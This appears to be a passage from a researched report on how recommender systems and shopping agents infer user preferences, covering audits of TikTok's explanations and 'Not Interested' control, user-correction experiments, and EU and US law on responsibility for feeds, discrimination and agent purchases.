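The researchers tested the method on 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose between films. Everyone made 20 choices. In each experiment, one group only made choices. The other two groups also saw three inferences with each choice, such as how much they liked emotional depth. One of these groups could affirm or remove each inference, and the other could move it along a five-step scale from "skip" to "love". The table shows the gain in accuracy on choices the model had not seen.

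| Change to the model | Moral dilemmas (percentage points) | Films (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions instead of ten random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding affirmed and removed inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Adding inferences moved along the scale | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The second and third rows show gains over the named dimensions alone. Affirming and removing inferences produced no detectable improvement for films, since the −0.7 is not reliably different from zero. Corrections helped most when the model had few observed choices to learn from, and helped less as that number grew.

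Random dimensions are easy to beat, so the researchers also compared the named dimensions with the ten unnamed dimensions that capture the most variation among the options. The named dimensions were more accurate for dilemmas. For films, they were about equally accurate, so their advantage there was that they made the model readable.

The named dimensions also leave out a lot. They captured about 15% of the variation among dilemmas and among films, and 15 dimensions captured only 6% of the variation among chatbot answers. A person can correct the model's estimate of how much she likes emotional depth, but if she chose a film for its lead actor and no dimension covers actors, there is no estimate for her to correct. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that the dimensions may carry biases from the language model that generated them, and they did not check the dimensions against an independent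 list.

### People approved of profiles that predicted no better

After making their choices, participants in the two editing groups compared two summaries of their preferences, one that used their corrections and one that did not. They preferred the corrected summary in both experiments. Those who had affirmed or removed inferences about films favoured it by an average of 1.07 on a six-point scale centred on zero, compared with 0.47 for dilemmas. The film group also rated the corrected model's prediction of a new choice as more accurate, even though their corrections had not improved its accuracy.

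The comparison is imperfect because the summaries used settings that the researchers had fixed beforehand, while the accuracy figures come from settings they tuned afterwards. But the paper reports that the original settings tended to understate the gains in accuracy, so the tuning is unlikely to have hidden an improvement. Each person also rated only one prediction from each model, and the researchers chose pairs on which the models disagreed where possible.

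A user's approval therefore does not show that an inference is accurate. People may like a corrected profile because it repeats what they have just said about themselves, or because it flatters them. The language model described low emotional depth as "minimal character development" and gave *Meet the Spartans* as an example, with *The Color Purple* as the example of high emotional depth. Someone who mostly watches silly comedies might still gladly agree that they like depth. The experiment did not test these explanations. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants judged AI and human annotators equally accurate but preferred the AI overall, citing its clarity, consistency and formatting.

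Accuracy here means predicting the next choice, so it tests revealed preference. If a viewer agrees that she likes serious films and then picks a comedy, the taste she affirmed may be a considered preference or only wishful thinking. Neither her agreement nor her next choice would settle which, but someone could ask her a week later whether she was glad she had watched the comedy.

The same caution applies when companies use users' approval to measure accuracy. For example, the accuracy figure for Meta's CLEAR comes entirely from users' ratings, which cannot show that the interests they accepted caused the recommendations. To test that, Meta would have to delete an accepted interest from the profiles of randomly chosen users and see whether their feeds changed.

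## Do the explanations and controls given to users work?

Only Meta can randomly delete interests from its users' profiles, so outsiders who want to test a platform's explanations and controls have to create their own accounts, which researchers call sock puppets. A program operates each account from the start, so the researchers know exactly what it has watched, liked and skipped.

They can use these accounts to check whether a "Why am I seeing this?" notice names the factors that put a video in a user's feed, and whether a button for seeing less of a topic changes what the user sees next. Users can't easily check either themselves, and a notice may satisfy them without naming those factors.

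### Reasons that could not be true

Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, used sock puppet accounts to check the reasons TikTok gives for recommending a video, comparing them with information about the video and with the account's behaviour. TikTok told one account "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it recommended, although the account had never commented on anything. TikTok also always included some generic reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country".

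The generic reason may well be true, but it applies equally to everyone in the country, so a viewer can't learn from it what TikTok has inferred about her. A viewer who sometimes comments would probably believe the false reason, and might stop commenting in the hope of seeing fewer such videos.

Checking a platform's stated reason for a recommendation against the user's activity can prove the reason false, but can't prove that it explains the recommendation. Suppose an account has liked ten cooking videos, and TikTok cites those likes when it recommends another. The account did like those videos, but the recommendation may have depended entirely on watch time. To test whether the likes had any effect, researchers would have to compare accounts that differ only in their likes.

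These results date from 2024, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) reran other audits of TikTok in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*. They used only a similarity measure from Mousavi and colleagues and did not recheck the reasons TikTok gives users. TikTok may have corrected those reasons since.

### Explanations that satisfy

Alam, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the “Why”*, asked 120 people to judge explanations from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. The experiment used vignettes, or short descriptions of situations, instead of participants' own feeds. Participants rated how clear, understandable and useful for taking action the explanations were, and how trusting, satisfied and sceptical they felt. They were generally satisfied, but many doubted that the platforms fully disclose how their algorithms work.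 People who understood algorithms better rated the explanations more favourably, and their understanding affected ratings more than the platform or the style of explanation did.

The experiment measured only what people thought of the explanations, so it can't show whether any of them were faithful. An explanation such as "You commented on similar videos" is short and clear, so people could rate it highly even when it is false.

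Alam and colleagues conclude that users need both better design and more knowledge of algorithms. That knowledge would help a user understand an accurate explanation, but she still would not know which signals TikTok used for a particular video. She might even find a false explanation that cites her comments more convincing, because she knows that platforms use comments.

Another approach is to let users see and change the ranking itself. DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, describe MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky, as meant to do this. If the settings users see are the ones that rank the posts, users can test an explanation by changing a setting and watching which posts move.

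### What "Not Interested" does on TikTok

Controls are easier to test than explanations because their effects should be visible in the feed. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, compared two ways of rejecting a topic in TikTok's mobile app, skipping its videos and marking them "Not Interested". Users can find the "Not Interested" option only in the share menu or by holding a finger on the video.

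The researchers first gave each account an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting. The account searched for the topic and watched the first 25 results. It then went through 200 videos in its feed, watching those on the topic in full and skipping the rest within two seconds. A language model classified the videos as on or off topic, and its labels matched the majority view of four human raters about 95% of the time.

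TikTok quickly inferred each account's interest. Out of 200 videos each, the cooking account received 89 about cooking, the betting account 89 about betting and the fitness account 76 about fitness. Accounts that skipped every video received 17 about cooking and three about each of the other topics.

To measure a control's effect, the researchers needed to know what the feed would have looked like without it. They recorded the viewing data that the app sent to TikTok from an account, then sent the same data from new accounts. This gave them several accounts with the same history, which they could then use in different ways. In a check, four copied accounts received about as many cooking videos as the original.

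A first trial compared copies of a cooking account. Cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for copies that kept watching them, 16% for copies that skipped them, and 4.75% for copies that marked them "Not Interested". This last share was not reliably different from the share for accounts with no interest in cooking. The copies that used the button had watched each cooking video before rejecting it, so the button seems to have outweighed the watching.

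The researchers then ran five experiments on each topic and added another stage. After an account had rejected a topic for 200 videos, it began watching that topic again, while a copy continued to reject it. The researchers counted a "relapse" if the first account received reliably more videos on the topic than the copy did over the next 200 videos.

| Topic | "Not Interested" worked better than skipping | Relapse after skipping | Relapse after "Not Interested" |
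|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 runs | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

The button therefore reduced unwanted topics, and its effect usually lasted better than that of skipping. But in a third of the runs, the topic came back within 200 videos, or 100 minutes of viewing at 30 seconds each. The test may also have missed smaller relapses. If one account had received 24 videos on a topic and its copy only 10, the difference would not have counted.

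Whether TikTok is wrong to start recommending a topic again depends on why the person started watching it again. The accounts stopped pressing the button and also watched every video on the topic that appeared. Two people with identical viewing patterns could want different things. Someone who has rediscovered cooking would want TikTok to notice, while someone who is trying to stop gambling and gives in to a few betting clips one night would probably want TikTok to stick to her earlier request.

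Many users say that "Not Interested" doesn't work, and Kaplan and colleagues do not think their results prove these users wrong. A statistically clear reduction can still be smaller than a user expected, and few people would reject a topic as persistently as the automated accounts did. But people also have other interests, and the videos they enjoy may help displace the ones they don't.

### Telling Facebook what you want

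Rejecting a topic one video at a time takes a lot of effort. On 13 October 2026, Meta announced that Facebook users could describe what they want to see in their own words, adding or removing interests by writing to a chatbot, as Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*. They can also edit their list of inferred interests, as Instagram users can. Instagram first tested its list for Reels in October 2025 and has since extended it to the main feed, according to Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*.

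Meta says Facebook's recommendations can change within the same session and that it combines users' instructions with the signals it already has. In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, Trattner (2026) asks what happens when an instruction conflicts with what the user does later.

The published details only partly answer this question. When a user adds an interest, Facebook gives it extra weight for a limited period, according to Hutchinson's *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (2026). Behaviour may therefore regain its influence once the period ends, but we can't infer from this how long a removed interest stays removed. In *User Control*, a general guide to its platforms, Meta promises only that its systems take "Not interested" into account. The duration is known on Threads, another Meta app, where users can write a request that steers their feed for three days,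 according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*.

Trattner describes someone who reads about a serious illness for two weeks while a friend is having tests. The friend's results are reassuring, but her feed keeps showing her content about the illness. Under Trattner's proposal, she could pause the topic for a month, and opening a related article would not end the pause early. If she chose the milder "show less" option, the feed could still adapt to her behaviour. Platforms would also let her suspend one inferred interest without losing the others, and tell her how they would choose what to show instead.

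An instruction that lasts too long usually does less harm than one that lapses unnoticed. If it lasts too long, the user misses some videos and can reverse the setting, provided it is easy to find. If it lapses, someone who asked not to see diet videos may receive them again, and has to notice the pattern before she can object. This is a reason not to give later behaviour more weight, even though people change their minds and forget old instructions.

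Outsiders could test this on Facebook with the method that Kaplan and colleagues used on TikTok. They would set up two accounts with the same history, remove the same interest from both, and later use one of them to watch a few videos about it. No one seems to have published such a test of the new controls.

### Controls that people forget to use

Even a control that works may have little effect if people forget about it. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) built *Compass*, a browser extension that helps people think about what they want from YouTube Shorts and keeps adjusting the feed to match. A user writes a preference, such as "scientific fun facts", and marks it "See More" or "Avoid". As she scrolls, Compass sometimes asks whether a video fits one of her preferences. It can also suggest a new preference, for example when she dislikes a video game clip after watching several.

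YouTube learns mainly from behaviour, so Compass simulates the behaviour of someone with the user's stated preferences. When fewer than 6% of her videos over the past 48 hours match a "See More" preference, Compass searches for suitable videos, then plays and likes them in a background tab. If this has too little effect, it inserts matching videos into the feed. It also removes videos that match an "Avoid" preference before she sees them.

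Fifteen people took part in a ten-day study, each in up to five half-hour sessions. Eight used Compass, and seven used a simpler version without reminders or suggestions in the feed. The simpler version also filtered out unwanted videos, and it simulated behaviour once when someone added a "See More" preference. After that, people had to open a separate page to change their preferences or adjust the feed again.

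| Average per person | Compass | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of videos that matched "See More" preferences | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Times the person refined a preference | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Rounds of simulated behaviour | 21.5 | 5.9 |

The people with the simpler version made only one refinement to a preference in total, and one person forgot that the system existed. They pressed the button to readjust the feed fewer than two times each on average, even though their feeds matched their preferences less well than the other group's did. The two groups did not differ reliably in how much "Avoid" content they saw, perhaps because both versions filtered it.

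Compass users also felt more in control, and their feeds were about as varied as the other group's. They rated their time as better spent, but that difference was not reliable. The study therefore shows that Compass brought feeds closer to stated preferences, but gives only weak evidence that people were better off. Most preferences were about topics, such as Champions League football, rather than habits, such as watching for too long.

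The sample was small and came from a university population, and Barua and colleagues call their results suggestive. If many people used the method, the simulated views and likes could also distort other people's feeds.

### How long do audit results last?

An audit that uses automated accounts describes a platform at one moment, and the platform may soon change. Mosnar and colleagues tried to repeat two audits of what shapes a TikTok feed: Boeker and Urman's *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (2022) and Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues' *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024).

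The work took about nine person-months. The published code for the 2022 audit lacked essential parts, and the link to the code for the 2024 audit did not work. TikTok changed the structure of its web pages several times during the project. It also banned five of the automated accounts near the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. The researchers could not run the audit in Italy because TikTok banned accounts there too quickly.

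Several results had changed by early 2025. Watching videos for longer now had the strongest effect on the feed, whereas the earlier audits had found that following a creator did. Playing a video four times also had a strong effect, although the earlier audits had found little benefit from watching more than 75% of a video. Two accounts that behaved identically now received feeds that were only about 10% similar, compared with 35% in the 2022 audit. With so much variation between accounts that behave identically, comparing just one pair could easily mislead.

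TikTok may have changed its algorithm, but the methods could also explain some of the differences. Mosnar and colleagues requested their accounts' data from TikTok under European privacy law. The viewing records were almost complete, but likes and follows were missing for most accounts. They were also missing for ordinary accounts that people used only through the website, while likes and follows made in the mobile app appeared as expected. If TikTok ignored follows on the website, following would look unimportant in the audit even if it mattered a great deal in the app.

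The measured effect of a user's location also depended on how the researchers compared the hashtags on videos in different feeds. The effect was very large when they measured the share of hashtags that two videos had in common, but much smaller when they counted two videos as similar if they shared at least one hashtag.

These problems affect the other TikTok audits in different ways. Kaplan and colleagues used the mobile app and repeated each experiment five times, so missing signals and chance differences are less of a concern. But TikTok can change the effect of "Not Interested" at any time. Mousavi and colleagues could identify false reasons without measuring similarity, because an account that has never commented cannot have commented on similar videos. The 34% figure, however, may be out of date.

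Mosnar and colleagues recommend repeating audits over time and on several platforms, with accounts that behave more like real people. They also want platforms to stop banning accounts that researchers use for legitimate audits. Otherwise, a regulator who orders a company to fix a control may be unable to repeat the test that found the fault.

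## Who answers when a system acts on a wrong inference?

A regulator can order a company to fix a control only if a law makes the company responsible for it. When a preference model makes a mistake, several people and companies have usually contributed to it, and each can truthfully say that another could have prevented it.

Suppose a woman asks a shopping app for "good wireless headphones". Its agent buys a $100 pair, and she would have been happier with one that cost $50. If she complains, everyone involved can point to someone else:

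- The shop described the headphones accurately, and its "Overall Pick" label did not force anyone to buy them.
- The company behind the app left the choice to a language model, and it showed the woman the order before she confirmed it.
- The model's developer built it for general use, and the app company decided when the agent should ask questions.
- The annotators who helped to train the model compared chatbot answers and never saw any headphones.
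- The woman did not mention a budget, but nobody asked her for one.

When Global Witness accused Facebook of discrimination in job advertising, a spokesperson said that the system tries to "serve people ads they will be most interested in", which makes the result look like the users' own doing. In a hospital, a doctor could blame a model's prediction for a wrong decision, and the company that supplied the model could answer that the doctor was free to ignore the prediction.

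### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that we can fairly hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour. A machine that learns from data follows rules that no programmer wrote, so its makers and users often cannot predict what it will do in a new situation. The machine can't bear responsibility either, so for some harms nobody meets the conditions for responsibility.

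Critics reply that the gap comes from how we assign duties. The developer of a shopping agent cannot predict which customer will get the wrong headphones, but it can measure how strongly a shop's label changes the agent's choices, as researchers have done. Knowing that a kind of error is likely seems enough to justify a duty to look for it and compensate the people it harms. Employers already answer for mistakes by employees whose decisions they did not foresee. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice about a discounted fare, and made the airline pay.

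*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, points out that software tends to disperse accountability because a decision "seems to be made by no one". This can happen even when the software doesn't use machine learning. Over about twenty years, British courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud on evidence from faulty accounting software. The postmasters needed a different rule on the burden of proof. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence against it, so the postmasters had to find faults in a system they could not inspect.

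The critics are convincing about compensation and prevention, because a law can require both without blaming anybody. New EU product liability rules, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, make manufacturers pay for injuries and property damage caused by defective software, even if the manufacturers were not careless. The rules would not cover a buyer's disappointment with a pair of headphones.

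Matthias's argument is stronger on blame. If a company has tested its model carefully and the model fails in a way nobody foresaw, it may be sensible to make the company pay but unfair to blame it. A duty to explain the decision also requires somebody who can explain it, and developers often cannot tell why a reward model prefers one answer to another.

### What EU law requires of feeds

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, is the EU's main law on feeds. It has extra rules for "very large" platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

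| Duty | Who has it | Who can use the result |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose the main parameters of the recommender (Article 27) | All but the smallest platforms | Anyone who reads the terms and conditions |
| Offer a version of each recommender without profiling (Article 38) | Very large platforms | Users |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, such as harm to mental health (Articles 34 and 35) | Very large platforms | Regulators and auditors |
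| Give researchers access to data (Article 40) | Very large platforms | Researchers, and the public if they publish |

Under Article 27, platforms must explain in plain language why they suggest certain content and how much each main factor counts. The law firm Freshfields lists watch history, time spent and location as example factors, and notes that outside auditors must check the largest platforms every year. But the disclosure only describes how the system works in general, so someone who put her phone down during a furniture video could learn that watch time matters a lot, but not that the feed now treats her as a furniture enthusiast.

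Article 38 goes further by letting users refuse ranking based on profiling, which in EU law includes the automated evaluation of people's preferences and interests. They can switch to a chronological feed, for example. But the article gives them no right to correct individual inferences, so they have to give up the useful ones along with the wrong ones.

### The Dutch case about Meta's feed

Facebook and Instagram used to return people to the profiled feed each time they reopened the app, even if they had chosen the chronological one. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta over this shortly before the Dutch election of October 2025. On 2 October the District Court of Amsterdam ruled that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act (DSA). According to *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right* (Golunova, 2025), the court called the automatic reset a "dark pattern", or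 manipulative design, because having to choose repeatedly wears people out. The court gave Meta two weeks to make the choice permanent for Dutch users. The penalty for missing the deadline was €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

The judges also had to decide what a user's behaviour meant. In a passage quoted in *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026), they reasoned that choosing the chronological feed takes a deliberate step, while moving to another part of the app is not a deliberate decision to return to profiling. The court therefore refused to let an ambiguous action override a preference the user had clearly stated. It applied this reasoning to a single setting, but someone who has asked not to see diet videos and then watches one could make a similar argument.

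Meta appealed but withdrew its objections to the substance of the ruling one working day before the hearing, according to EDRi's *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom* (2026), an account by the group that had sued. Reuters' *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* (2026) reports that the appeals court upheld the order on 10 March 2026 and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Meta then appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which had not yet ruled when Fabbri wrote in July. The order covers only the Netherlands, and the European Commission has not issued official guidance on how such controls should work elsewhere.

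### The Commission's investigations

The European Commission can fine a very large platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Digital Services Act. It first issues preliminary findings, and the company can reply to them. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had not given researchers adequate access to public data (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Without such data, outsiders have to rely on automated accounts that a platform can ban.

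In February 2026 the Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender. TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spent on the app at night and how often people opened it, according to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA* (2026). The Commission also considered TikTok's screen-time tools ineffective because users can easily dismiss them. This fits the model of a viewer with a deliberate and an impulsive self, since a reminder in the middle of a session leaves the decision to the impulsive self.

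TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", as Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports.

The Commission made similar findings about Facebook and Instagram on 10 July 2026. It expects Meta to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". The law firm Slaughter and May objects that the DSA neither defines nor explicitly prohibits addictive design. It argues that the Commission is forcing companies to redesign their products on a vague legal basis, before a planned Digital Fairness Act addresses the subject. It also argues that the changes could hurt creators and small businesses that depend on the platforms.

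The objection about vagueness has some merit, because a company should be able to find out in advance what the law requires. But the DSA explicitly requires large platforms to assess and reduce risks to users' wellbeing. A regulator could hardly enforce that duty if it had to ignore the recommender, which decides what people see. The Commission could make it easier to judge whether a feed had become "less engagement-oriented" by naming a measure, such as how often users say they wanted to see a video.

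The European Commission issued another preliminary finding about TikTok on 6 November 2026. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach of Digital Services* describes how the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even if the content is about sadness, isolation or body image. Dittmer (2026) welcomes the case in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* but wants binding rules on design rather than quick fixes.

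None of these findings on data access, addictive design or rabbit holes seems to have become final by early December 2026. The European Commission has moved faster on some related issues. On 30 November it made Meta's promises on reporting illegal content and challenging moderation decisions legally binding, according to its *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. It had also fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, so a preliminary finding can lead to a penalty.

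A weakness of the duty to assess risks is that platforms write the assessments themselves. For example, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta had identified the risk of scam advertisements, but it remained largely unchanged over the company's first four annual assessments.

### Who has to prove discrimination?

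Job seekers cannot easily prove that an algorithm has discriminated against them, because they never see the advertisements they missed. European equality law reduces this problem by shifting the burden of proof. If complainants establish facts that suggest discrimination, the company has to show that there was none.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights applied this rule to Facebook's job advertisements on 18 February 2025. It accepted that the gender skew in Global Witness's experiments created a presumption of indirect discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage. Meta failed to rebut the presumption. According to the complainants' lawyers at Prakken d'Oliveira, the Institute held that Meta has a duty of care to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and to counteract it.

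The ruling makes it harder for Meta to blame its users. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* explains that the algorithm learns from what people click on and may reinforce stereotypes if nobody monitors it. The Institute treated this as a reason for Meta to monitor the system rather than an excuse.

The Institute had taken a similar view of Breeze, a Dutch dating app, in 2023. Breeze suspected that its matching algorithm disadvantaged dark-skinned users. The Institute found the suspicion justified and decided that Breeze must prevent the discrimination (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025, *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case*).

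On 10 October 2025, France's Défenseur des droits, an independent rights watchdog, also found indirect sex discrimination in Facebook's job advertising. It recommended changes and gave Meta three months to report on them. Meta said it disagreed and was assessing its options, according to NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*.

Neither body forced Meta to change anything. Dotto's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* reports that the Dutch decision is not legally binding, although a court would have to consider it if the case went further. Meta had earlier responded to such criticism by saying that it does not let advertisers target job ads by gender. That does not address the complaint, which is about the choices Meta's own system makes after an advertiser has selected a broad audience.

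### Automated decisions and the AI Act

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal effects or affect a person in a similarly significant way. A company may still make such decisions under a contract, with the person's explicit consent, or if a law allows it. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

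Most feeds probably fall outside this article, because a badly chosen video rarely affects someone as much as a refused loan. European data protection authorities have said the same of most targeted advertising, with exceptions such as advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities. The article would more likely cover a system that repeatedly hides jobs from someone, though she would have to find out that it was happening.

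Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company might avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the model recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, when it ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A hospital that almost always followed a model's prediction of a patient's wishes might face a similar argument.

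The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Their providers must manage risks, check training data for bias, keep logs and make human oversight possible. High-risk uses include recruitment, including the placing of targeted job advertisements, credit assessment and systems intended to influence how people vote. Ordinary video feeds and shopping agents are not on the list. A predictor of patients' wishes could be high-risk if it counted as a medical device. The Act also bans AI systems that use manipulative techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm, but this ban would not cover a feed that merely misjudges someone's taste.

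An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the main duties for employment, credit and similar uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Duties for AI in products such as medical devices start in 2028. The amendment also gives companies a broader legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This could ease the shortage of demographic data that hampers audits of advertising.

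### Are American platforms liable for recommendations?

The United States has no general federal law like the DSA, so people who blame a feed for harm usually have to sue. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, can block these suits because it prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher or speaker of what its users post. Courts disagree about whether recommending a post is part of publishing it or is the platform's own conduct.

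In 2024 a federal appeals court allowed a mother to sue TikTok after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a "blackout challenge" that the app had recommended. The court treated the recommendation as TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 does not protect. But in 2025 another federal appeals court rejected a suit against Facebook by the daughter of a man killed in the Charleston church shooting. She argued that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalise the killer. The court treated ranking as part of publishing, so Section 230 protected the company.

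If a recommendation is the platform's own speech, the platform may lose Section 230 protection but claim First Amendment protection, which limits the government's power to regulate speech. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that some ranking by platforms is protected expression, but it explicitly left open the case of feeds that only respond to users' behaviour and give them what they appear to want. A company that defends its feed as merely reflecting its users' preferences may therefore find it harder to claim the ranking as its own expression.

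Discrimination law is another way to hold platforms responsible, and it has already led to Meta's settlement over housing advertisements. Real Women in Trucking has filed a charge against Meta with the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law. The charge relies on Meta's own data about many job advertisements, according to the group's law firm, Gupta Wessler. A charge is only an accusation, but this one shows that complainants can sometimes build a case from figures the platform provides.

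### Who has to pay for an agent's purchase?

Under American law, the woman who asked for headphones probably has to pay for them. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, a contract made by an "electronic agent" (a program that acts without a person reviewing each step) can be valid even if nobody read the terms or knew what the program did. The law generally treats the program as the customer's tool, so the purchase counts as hers.

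The Act, drafted in 1999, does let people cancel some mistaken transactions. A customer who types 100 instead of 10 on a shop's website, for example, can cancel if she acts promptly and the site gave her no chance to correct the error. But the rule was written for people who make a mistake while dealing with another party's program, and it does not clearly cover a customer whose own agent misjudged what she wanted.

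Her case would be stronger if she had set a limit of $60 and the agent had exceeded it. The shop could still reply that it could not have known about the limit. She might then claim against the company that supplied the agent, but its terms of service may restrict what she can recover. Courts seem to have decided few such disputes about agents that run on language models.

A confirmation screen weakens her position further, because pressing the button makes the purchase much more clearly her own act. If the screen shows only the chosen pair, the company can shift legal responsibility to her without giving her the information she needs to notice the mistake.

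In the EU she would usually have an easier remedy, because consumers can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. She might have to pay for return postage, but nobody would have to establish whether the shop, the app company, the developer or she herself had caused the mistake. The rule has exceptions, such as concert tickets for a particular date, and she would still have to notice that a better pair existed. American federal law gives online shoppers no comparable general right, so they depend on the shop's returns policy.

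### Is disclosure enough without a right to correct?

Critics of disclosure rules argue that knowing how a system works does people little good if they cannot change what it has concluded about them. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes an American system that assessed how much home care sick people needed. One field asked about foot problems, and an assessor recorded that one person had none because the person was an amputee. A human decision-maker could have taken that explanation into account, but the software had no field for it. Feeds have similar limits. A viewer can mark a furniture video "Not Interested", but cannot explain that it kept playing only because they were answering the door.

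The GDPR gives people a right to correct inaccurate personal data, but the viewer's log is accurate, since the video did play for four minutes. The model drew the wrong inference from it, and the company could argue that a prediction about her future interests is neither true nor false. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt made a broader version of this criticism in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). They proposed that companies should have to justify high-risk inferences before using them, and that people should be able to challenge the results.

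Companies raise three main objections to stronger duties: trade secrets, manipulation and cost. The trade-secret objection has some legal support, since the DSA lets platforms ask for changes to a researcher's data request if it would expose confidential information. But in a 2025 case about an automated credit check, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company cannot refuse an explanation simply by calling its method secret. It must show the disputed information to an authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests. A list of a user's inferred interests also gives competitors little help in copying the model that ranks her feed, and Meta already shows users such lists.

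The worry about manipulation is more serious. Sellers can already raise their sales by rewriting a listing to suit a shopping agent, and spammers would benefit from knowing a feed's exact weights. But this is mainly a reason against publishing technical details. It is a much weaker reason against privately showing a user what the system has inferred about her, or giving fuller information to auditors who must keep it confidential.

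The Dutch case provides some evidence of how much work such changes take. Meta told the court that the changes to its feed settings would be radical and take at least six to twelve months, according to Fabbri. But it introduced them on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling, although around 4% of users had to wait until at least mid-March because of technical problems. Storing one setting is easier than correcting an inference, however, which a model may make again from the same behaviour, and a small company would find either task harder than Meta did.

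Even a good right to correct would help only the people who use it. Fabbri asks whether users who gain more control over their feeds will exercise it, and the Commission seems unsure too. In August 2025 it invited bids for a project that would model, among other things, how often people use such controls. A right to correct also can't help some of the people whom wrong inferences harm most. A truck driver who never sees a job advertisement because the model underestimated her interest has nothing to correct, so she depends on the company's duty to monitor who sees the advertisement.
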